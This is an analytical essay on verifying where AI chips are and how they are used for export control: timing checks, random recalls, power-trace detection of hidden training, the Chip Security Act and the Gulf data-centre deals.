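Cameras can watch a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras in tamper-evident housings at nuclear sites. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar cameras for AI chips. Each would hold a cryptographic certificate proving which device took the footage, and would be in view of another camera that could record any tampering. The IAEA's cameras aren't on sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with such a certificate, but couldn't confirm that it also stamps the footage with a place and time.

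Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The directions have to be unpredictable because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Laser scanners around the racks, a safeguard borrowed from nuclear verification, can also register any movement, so a cheat would have to fake video and scanner data that agree with each other.

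Video shows only the outside of a server, so it has the same problem with stickers as a visit, with the added limit that the auditor can't touch the machine. It also covers only declared rooms. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Cameras in a Malaysian data hall could likewise confirm that 400 declared chips are in their racks while another 4,000 are being shipped to Shenzhen.

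### Recalling random chips

BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send in those chips. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to hand each chip to an established courier, which takes it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there examine the chip and return it. The short deadline makes it harder for the owner to bring a chip back from another country first, although short flights within Asia might still allow it. The scheme could start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

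A few recalls can reveal a large gap. Let *f* be the share of the chips that have gone. A chip picked at random is still there with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such chips are all still there with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, BIS would find at least one missing chip in 30 recalls with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the probability with 30 recalls falls to about a quarter, and BIS would need about 300 recalls to reach 95%.

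| Share of chips gone | 10 recalls | 30 recalls | 100 recalls | 300 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The formula works only if BIS chooses at random from an accurate register. If someone at the company can predict or influence the choice, the percentages are meaningless. If a chip isn't on the register, BIS can never pick it, however many recalls it makes. No such register exists, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign reseller and government would supply the information needed to keep one complete.

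With a good register, recall would work well for detecting the largest suspected losses. If the 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China, they would make up 37% of the company's 136,000 GPUs, and ten recalls would have about a 99% chance of selecting at least one of them.

The number of recalls needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Recalling 30 chips is a trivial burden for a cloud company with 40,000, but it means recalling one chip in 13 at a data centre with 400. If that data centre had lost only four chips, BIS would have to recall about 210 for a 95% chance of noticing.

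Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would barely notice the disruption, because they already replace faulty chips routinely. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, so 30 recalls a year would more than quadruple the number of removals. The argument is stronger if BIS samples a whole country. Among 200,000 chips, about 900 would fail each year, and 30 recalls would add little to that. But a company that had lost all of its 2,000 chips would then account for only 1% of the register, so BIS would need about 300 recalls to have a good chance of catching it.

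Newer hardware may also be more awkward to send. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, two accelerators share a board with an ordinary processor, so recalling one chip means recalling all three. The researchers suggest that BIS could lend owners replacements from a reserve, but BIS would have to buy them first.

Experts disagree about how good mail-in inspections are. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly as visits and timing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, considers them less robust than timing. The two sources probably disagree because they use different criteria. Avellar and Grunewald's rating reflects how hard a check is to evade, while CSET also considers how easily a regulator can repeat it, and mailing every chip to an embassy once a week isn't feasible.

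### Timing a chip's replies

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, can check every day where chips are by sending each one a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to get there and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* km of the landmark.

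Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore cannot get a reply from a chip in Hainan in under 20 milliseconds. The rest of mainland China is farther away.

| Reply time at Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | The chip may be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and can't be in mainland China |
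| 19 ms | 1,900 km | The chip is just too close to be in Hainan |
| 45 ms | 4,500 km | The chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because cables take detours and routers add delays. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on an online forum, points out that congestion varies with traffic, so a fixed allowance for it will cause false alarms.

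Repeating the test can greatly reduce false alarms, because a delay can make a chip look too far away but not too close. Suppose a landmark tests 100,000 honest chips and 1% answer too slowly, giving 1,000 false alarms. If it tests each chip three times and keeps the fastest reply, the expected number falls to 0.1, provided the delays are unrelated. In practice, the delays are often related. A data centre with a permanently indirect connection will fail every time, and somebody will have to find out why or put a landmark closer to it.

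The check is also harder near the Chinese border. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is easy to tell apart from one in China, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. Any time the chip spends preparing its reply adds to the measured distance, at 100 km per millisecond. This limitation matters because Vietnam is one of the countries C4ADS found on the smuggling routes.

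Satellite positioning such as GPS is far more precise than timing, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that it suits chips badly because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and people can fake them. Timing is harder to fake, and it is precise enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

#### Why the chip has to sign its reply

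A fast reply shows only that some machine near the landmark answered. If any machine could answer, a smuggler could keep a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply for chips in Shenzhen. The check therefore needs hardware attestation to prove that the reply came from the chip itself.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
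3. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time puts an upper limit on how far away it can be.

All this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract it. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Telling a million chips apart is much harder, though, and a chip's physical characteristics may shift as it ages.

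#### What has worked so far

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for the H100. A chip already on the market can therefore respond as the check requires, so manufacturers may not need to design new hardware. The prototype doesn't show how well a worldwide network would work, or how well the check would resist an owner determined to defeat it.

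Nvidia is developing its own version, which uses the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers and is due to appear first on Blackwell chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Customers choose whether to install the software, so it can help honest companies track their inventory but is nearly useless against smugglers, who won't install it.

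#### What it would cost

Published cost estimates are low. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's later report, also published by IAPS, estimates under $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Their higher estimate is presumably for a network large enough to use at scale.

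Even at $12.5 million a year, a network covering 500,000 chips would cost only $25 per chip annually, and each chip sells for around $30,000. But running the servers probably costs less than the other work, which includes keeping the register up to date, calling the owners of chips that don't respond, and sending inspectors when the owners' answers are unsatisfactory. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems closer to the truth.

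#### Chips in boxes

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. It has neither during shipping and storage, so the timing check would not detect a diversion while it was happening.

This is a serious limitation, because the front buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly received the servers only to pass them on to China. At most, a timing system could have shown that thousands of chips were late in reporting from their declared location. That would have been useful evidence only if someone had set a deadline for reporting.

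US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers work while chips are in transit, when the timing check doesn't, but they are practical only for shipments officials already suspect.

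#### Silence and interference

Smugglers can also keep a chip in China from ever contacting a landmark. Some legally held chips won't make contact either, since banks and government agencies often keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. Regulators will miss most smugglers if they ignore chips that don't make contact, but penalizing the owners of all such chips would also punish customers with good security. The sensible response is probably to visit the sites where these chips are supposed to be, so the automated system still needs inspectors.

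Someone with enough skill and money may also be able to distort the timing, and anyone who controlled the landmarks could falsify their measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest recording an expected location for every chip and placing landmarks densely around high-risk countries. These measures would make cheating harder but not impossible.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale. That seems too pessimistic about timing checks, which don't need a constant stream of positions. But the example is right, because a timing check would find nothing wrong with a chip that a barred company rents over the internet.

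CSET still favours timing despite these problems, backed by inspections to follow up leads. It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks. Nvidia is running the servers for its own version, so it would be checking on its own customers. Under CSET's proposal, a single organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each owner could say that someone else was responsible for the chip.

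### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025 to make checks like these compulsory. The bill also promised the industry larger and simpler shipments to more countries once officials could tell where the chips were. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version unanimously in March 2026.

In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" on every data-centre AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Commerce Secretary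 names. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and the requirement also appears to leave out chips already abroad unless someone sells or moves them again.

The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. The last column assumes, for illustration, that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
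| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms become compulsory | One year | End of 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Two years after the review | End of 2030 |

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and later versions give it a year. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, complains about this delay in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and blames industry pressure. A year does look long for a technique that researchers have already tried on the H100, but less so if Commerce also has to set up a register and choose someone to run the landmarks.

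#### What Commerce may choose

The act doesn't say that chips must report their location. Its definition of a chip security mechanism includes four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that all the chips are accounted for
- timing checks with a trusted landmark
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a country of concern.

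Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could let Microsoft attest to the chips in its own data centres, provided Microsoft keeps secure and continuous control of them, but require timing checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia. This flexibility makes sense, and CSET also recommends starting flexibly so that companies can test different systems.

It also means the act could achieve very little. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, and that a company with something to hide could use the warning. A future Commerce Secretary who disliked the act could comply with its wording by accepting one scheduled inventory a year. A company could then fill a room with dummy servers again before the inspectors arrived.

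Commerce has discretion over several provisions. The March version said that the final rule would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, but the June version says only that the rule "may" require this. Random recall and timing both need a register of every covered chip's location and end user, which Commerce may keep but isn't required to. Commerce can also waive the requirements altogether, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it finds that they would burden American competitiveness too much and that several other conditions apply.

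#### The defence bill

The defence bill is the act's best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for including a group of chip measures in it, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A senior House Republican released the negotiated text on 8 December.

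The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then still needed final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a report on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip lobby, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association and TechNet, another industry group, had already written to the House committee to object to "burdensome" requirements and ask for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

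Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, has given a different account of the companies' views. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster isn't neutral, because he wants the bill to pass. But his account fits what Nvidia has said about its own software, and Nvidia belongs to the association that called the idea potentially infeasible.

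The two sides may be talking about different things. An engineer who says "we can do this" probably means that a chip can respond to a landmark and that the software is not hard to write. The association can reasonably reply that nobody has run such a system on a million chips in dozens of countries, with owners who sometimes cheat. The June text partly addresses this concern. It requires an assessment of costs and feasibility before the rules, and includes a clarification that the act doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. After those concessions, it is hard to defend calling location checks "infeasible", though it is still fair to call them untested.

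Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. This goes well beyond checking a chip's location, since a chip without a valid licence presumably could not join a network.

### Fears of a back door

Critics of location checks worry that they could create a back door, a hidden way into a device that its owner hasn't approved. If a chip responds to American servers, those servers could later be used to control it, or hackers could break in through the same software. Critics often cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American law enforcement to read messages.

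The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip. It argues that the Clipper Chip let the government decrypt private messages, while a location check reveals roughly where a chip is. This distinction is technically sound, because signing a random number doesn't require access to the customer's data or the power to switch the chip off. But the check adds software that accepts messages from outside, and such software can create an unintended security weakness if it is badly written.

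The group also argues that fears of surveillance are unfounded because companies, not the government, would receive the location data and would report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is only partly reassuring, because the US House text of June 2026 lets Commerce verify the location of exported chips itself, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. A foreign bank might reasonably conclude that the American government would know where its computers are.

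The text also says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside a permitted area. Foreign customers may want a stronger promise, because the clause doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring these features under some other power, and a later Congress could change it.

China has already made use of such fears. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued publicly that they never should have them. Beijing published no evidence of a back door, and it had commercial reasons to cast doubt on the H20, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese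 chips. Still, the episode showed Nvidia that a mere proposal in Congress could cause trouble with customers.

According to Transformer, Nvidia sees back doors and tracking as the same problem, because both could make overseas customers trust it less and buy elsewhere. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reports that John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, also thinks compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told the programme that built-in tracking could deter smugglers.

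How much business Nvidia would lose depends on the alternatives. A buyer in Indonesia who dislikes tracking can look at Huawei's chips, but few companies that can get a B200 would choose a Huawei chip to avoid a location check. Buyers might also benefit from the checks. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that verified locations could make trade with partners easier, which would appeal to Malaysia now that most of its buyers need licences. But the June text only asks Commerce to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with location verification, so Malaysian buyers would have to accept the checks before they knew whether licensing would become easier.

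## Checking what chips and models are used for

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, but not what it is being used for. For that, an auditor needs trustworthy records of the chip's work. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a claim about use from records that the user can't freely alter. A detailed spreadsheet that a data centre fills in about itself offers very little auditability, and less than a sealed meter on the data centre's supply cable that records only power use.

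An audit might try to establish how much computing a customer used, for what kind of work, and for what purpose. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples of what outsiders can verify now or in the near future. These include the amount of computing and how much of it went to training or to inference (running a finished model), but not the purpose of the work.

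### How much computing

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers work out each large customer's total from their logs and bills, and report it twice a year. The formula is

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 40% utilisation is realistic for training. The total is

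10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about what DeepSeek used to train V3.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, because it charges for them. Utilisation is less certain, and a provider that can't measure it would use a default figure or estimate it from power consumption. If the report assumed 40% and the chips ran at 20%, the customer would have done half as much work as the report claimed. The number format matters too, since an H100's peak speed doubles when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is good enough to tell a large training run from a bank's chatbot, but it is a poor basis for enforcing an exact limit. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule avoids this problem, because a provider only has to count chips.

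Reporting twice a year is also slow. A customer that trains a model from January to March could use it for three months before the report is due.

Comparing a provider's usage logs with its customer bills will expose mistakes, but a dishonest provider can change both. The electricity bill is harder to fake. A thousand H100s in working servers draw more than a megawatt, so a provider that claims its data halls are idle shouldn't be buying that much power.

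An auditor can also work by elimination, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the auditor checks it, partly by re-running some of the jobs. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. This only works if the register is nearly complete. Ten thousand H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the owner can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% is still enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust with the owner's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

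#### Splitting the work

A customer can avoid a single provider's count, like the TPP threshold, by splitting its work among several clouds. If it split the 1,000 chips evenly among four clouds, its work at each would fall below a reporting threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The four clouds could then add up their figures for the customer.

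To catch a training run split across several clouds, the providers would first have to realise they shared a customer, which is difficult if the customer used a different shell company each time. A provider that stayed out of the detection scheme would also attract the customers the scheme was meant to find. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) add in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that catching a split run depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. Otherwise, each provider sees only a medium-sized customer with unremarkable activity.

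### Training or inference

Training leaves a different physical trace from inference. In inference, data passes through the model once to produce an answer. Training starts with the same pass, but the chip then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and finally updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the first. As this cycle repeats, the chip's power draw rises and falls in a pattern.

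Researchers tested several ways of detecting the pattern in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, and collected them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used a similar probe but gave the detector only recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. For *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

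| Study | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43–87% detected, for the hardest disguises the detector had not seen before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of classifications correct | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
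| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected over a day, for the strongest disguise |

In both of the first two studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a little training into a lot of inference and changed only a small set of added weights. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights update, which raised the detection rate for this disguise to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the detector. One version of the evader ran a copy of the detector and trained only while the copy flagged nothing.

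Disguising training wastes a lot of computing, which may matter more than the exact detection rates. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the only disguise that worked was extreme variation in the amount of work per training step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but in small-scale tests it took roughly two to four times as much computing to train a model equally well. A company that rented barred chips and disguised its training in these ways would lose between about a quarter and three quarters of the chips' useful computing power.

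#### How far to trust the readings

The built-in readings reach the auditor through software that the chip's owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an owner could fake them, or replay the readings from a permitted job while running something else. The readings are therefore useful to a cloud provider watching its tenants, who normally can't tamper with the provider's software, but much less useful to a regulator that suspects the provider.

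An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Kimpson's detector also has a weakness, because it learns what is normal from recordings made on the owner's chips. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, 18 five-second recordings of training, which would be easy to overlook among the 340 recordings of permitted work, were enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely.

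False alarms would be a nuisance with many chips. Kimpson's detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. An auditor could probably ignore alarms that don't appear on many chips at once.

The experiments were also much smaller than a real data centre. Both probe studies used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips together and detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training. This is encouraging for larger clusters, because chips that train together must constantly exchange results, and that traffic is hard to disguise.

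#### Finer distinctions

Telling one model from another is harder. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that could identify which family of model was running with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it made the work take at least 13 times as long, which no cloud provider would accept.

None of the four experiments tried to distinguish recommender systems from language models, which a cloud provider must do to apply the exemption in the November 2026 rule. Kimpson and colleagues concede that their meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle will trigger it. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models can now gain ability from extra computing when they answer, so a regulator that watched only for training would miss some of what it cared about.

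### What the work was for

Different uses can look the same on the chip, so better sensors wouldn't show what the computation was for. For example, an army's supply office and a supermarket chain might use the same model to plan lorry routes and differ only in what their lorries carry.

The questions customers ask a model may not show whether they are using it for military or civilian work. A request to route 40 lorries around a closed bridge could come from an army or a haulage company. A developer that hosts its own model can read such requests and will sometimes catch a careless user, such as one who asks about missile parts. But customers with confidential work often negotiate contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their questions, and reading every request would invade the privacy of many people who had done nothing wrong.

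An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the machine. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both methods have strong precedent in other fields. An engineer at the supply office, for example, knows what is in the lorries. An audit of computing can still help by showing that a stated purpose is implausible. A company that claims to plan lorry routes would need to explain why it spent three months training a model on 5,000 chips.

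### Protected execution

Protected execution, which the industry calls confidential computing, runs a program in a sealed part of the machine that even the machine's administrator can't read. Recent Nvidia chips support it. It also lets an outsider check which program is running:

1. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
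2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

Hardware attestation can cover software as well as the chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest using fingerprints of model weights to confirm that the model a company offers to customers is the one that evaluators tested, which would otherwise be difficult for outsiders to know.

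A valid signature proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. It doesn't prove that the program's use is innocent, since an approved training program will train on whatever data the customer supplies. It also gives no information about other chips nearby. The outsider has to trust whoever approved the software, as well as the chip's manufacturer, which designs the hardware and certifies the keys. Researchers have broken some implementations of protected execution. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

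Protected execution can help or hinder an auditor. It helps a developer keep its weights from the staff of a foreign data centre, but it also hides a tenant's work from the cloud provider. The provider learns more only if the tenant agrees to run an approved program that keeps a log for the provider.

### Chips that enforce licence terms

A chip could block work that its licence doesn't allow, instead of reporting on its work. The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor can control which other chips the AI chip connects to and save snapshots of the AI chip's memory to compare with the declared job. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

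Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the design as at an early stage, which makes their estimate look optimistic.

Simpler designs give up some of this control. Under one proposal, offline licensing, a chip's built-in software would stop it from working once a licence ran out. BIS could then limit how long a buyer used the chip without monitoring what the buyer did with it. Another option is to restrict a chip's connections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still send text answers to users, but it couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing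 technology, plus inspectors to check that nobody rewires the machines.

Engineers can program a chip to enforce limits on time, quantity and connections, but not a rule like "no military use", because the chip cannot detect who will read its output. Chips that enforce limits may also put off buyers, who already worry about back doors in chips that only report their location.

### Models on a customer's premises

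Some customers run a developer's model on their own servers, so their questions and the model's answers never pass through the developer's systems. The developer then has three main sources of information about how these customers use the model.

| Source | What the developer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who used the model, how much and what they asked | The customer keeps the logs and can edit or withhold them |
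| Remote updates | Whether the installation is still active, which version it runs and perhaps how heavily people use it | The customer can disconnect the machine |
| Licence terms | What the customer promised, and what the developer may demand to see | The developer usually needs a suspicion before it asks |

Protected execution could make the logs more reliable. The developer could encrypt the weights so that they work only inside an approved program, which could sign and number each log entry so that a missing one would be noticeable. The customer could not then run the model without creating a record. If the protection held, this would be far better than relying on licence terms.

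The customer may have good reasons to refuse these checks. Companies and governments often install models on their own premises because they don't want outsiders to see what they ask. A defence ministry won't send a foreign company a log of its planning, and it may keep the machine off the internet, which also rules out remote updates. Audits are therefore likely to be hardest for the most sensitive uses.

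A customer could agree to report only totals, such as how much text the model processed each month. The developer might notice from these totals that a system it sold for 50 clerks to use was processing as much text as 5,000 clerks would need, but it wouldn't know what the customer was using the system for.

### The Gulf data centres

Governments and companies have promised very large-scale checks on how chips are used in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The main local company is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group with historical ties to China. G42 said in February 2024 that it had divested from China and accepted US constraints, ThePrint reports. That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and planned to supply it with chips and model weights. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Microsoft said a binding agreement with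 assurances to the US and UAE governments backed the deal, but the parties don't appear to have published the text.

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A consortium led by G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a cluster there called Stargate UAE. The White House said the Emirati government had committed to aligning its national security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that construction of the buildings for the first 200 megawatts has finished. Two hundred megawatts would power about 100,000 chips at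 two kilowatts each.

#### What G42 has promised

The US government first approved a large direct sale to G42 in November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Times of AI's *G42 Receives US Approval for Importing Advanced AI Chips*. In a press release published by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said it would run the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The release lists safeguards including staff screening, access control, continuous monitoring and logging.

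In February 2026 G42 said it intended to develop an "assurance framework" that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised (The National, 2026). It hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, will copy the framework.

G42's announcement says it plans "token-level tracking" of computing, but doesn't explain whether a token is a piece of text that a model processes or a cryptographic credential. Counting pieces of text would measure the amount of work, while checking credentials might show which customer or program was responsible. Neither would show what the customer wanted the answers for, so it is hard to see how the framework could verify "authorized end-use" from these records alone.

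#### Who audits the chips

G42 names no outside auditor for the framework and gives no results. It mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean open access to the logs or just an occasional meeting. G42 has made firmer promises about its AI models. Finance Middle East reports that a separate safety framework commits the company to annual external reviews and public transparency reports, but these cover the risks of models, not how chips are used.

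BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with local authorities. But licence applications are one of its main opportunities to ask questions, and it no longer requires them for some buyers. In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) set out a rule that lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Microsoft, OpenAI and six other American companies got the same treatment. The usual controls on end users and end uses still apply, but the rule doesn't make licence-free access conditional on an audit or on reports about how the chips are used. It is unclear whether the reporting requirements from November 2025 cover chips that G42 buys without a licence.

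Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* calls the result "near-unfettered access". That seems right for buying chips, but G42 could still break the law through what it does with them afterwards.

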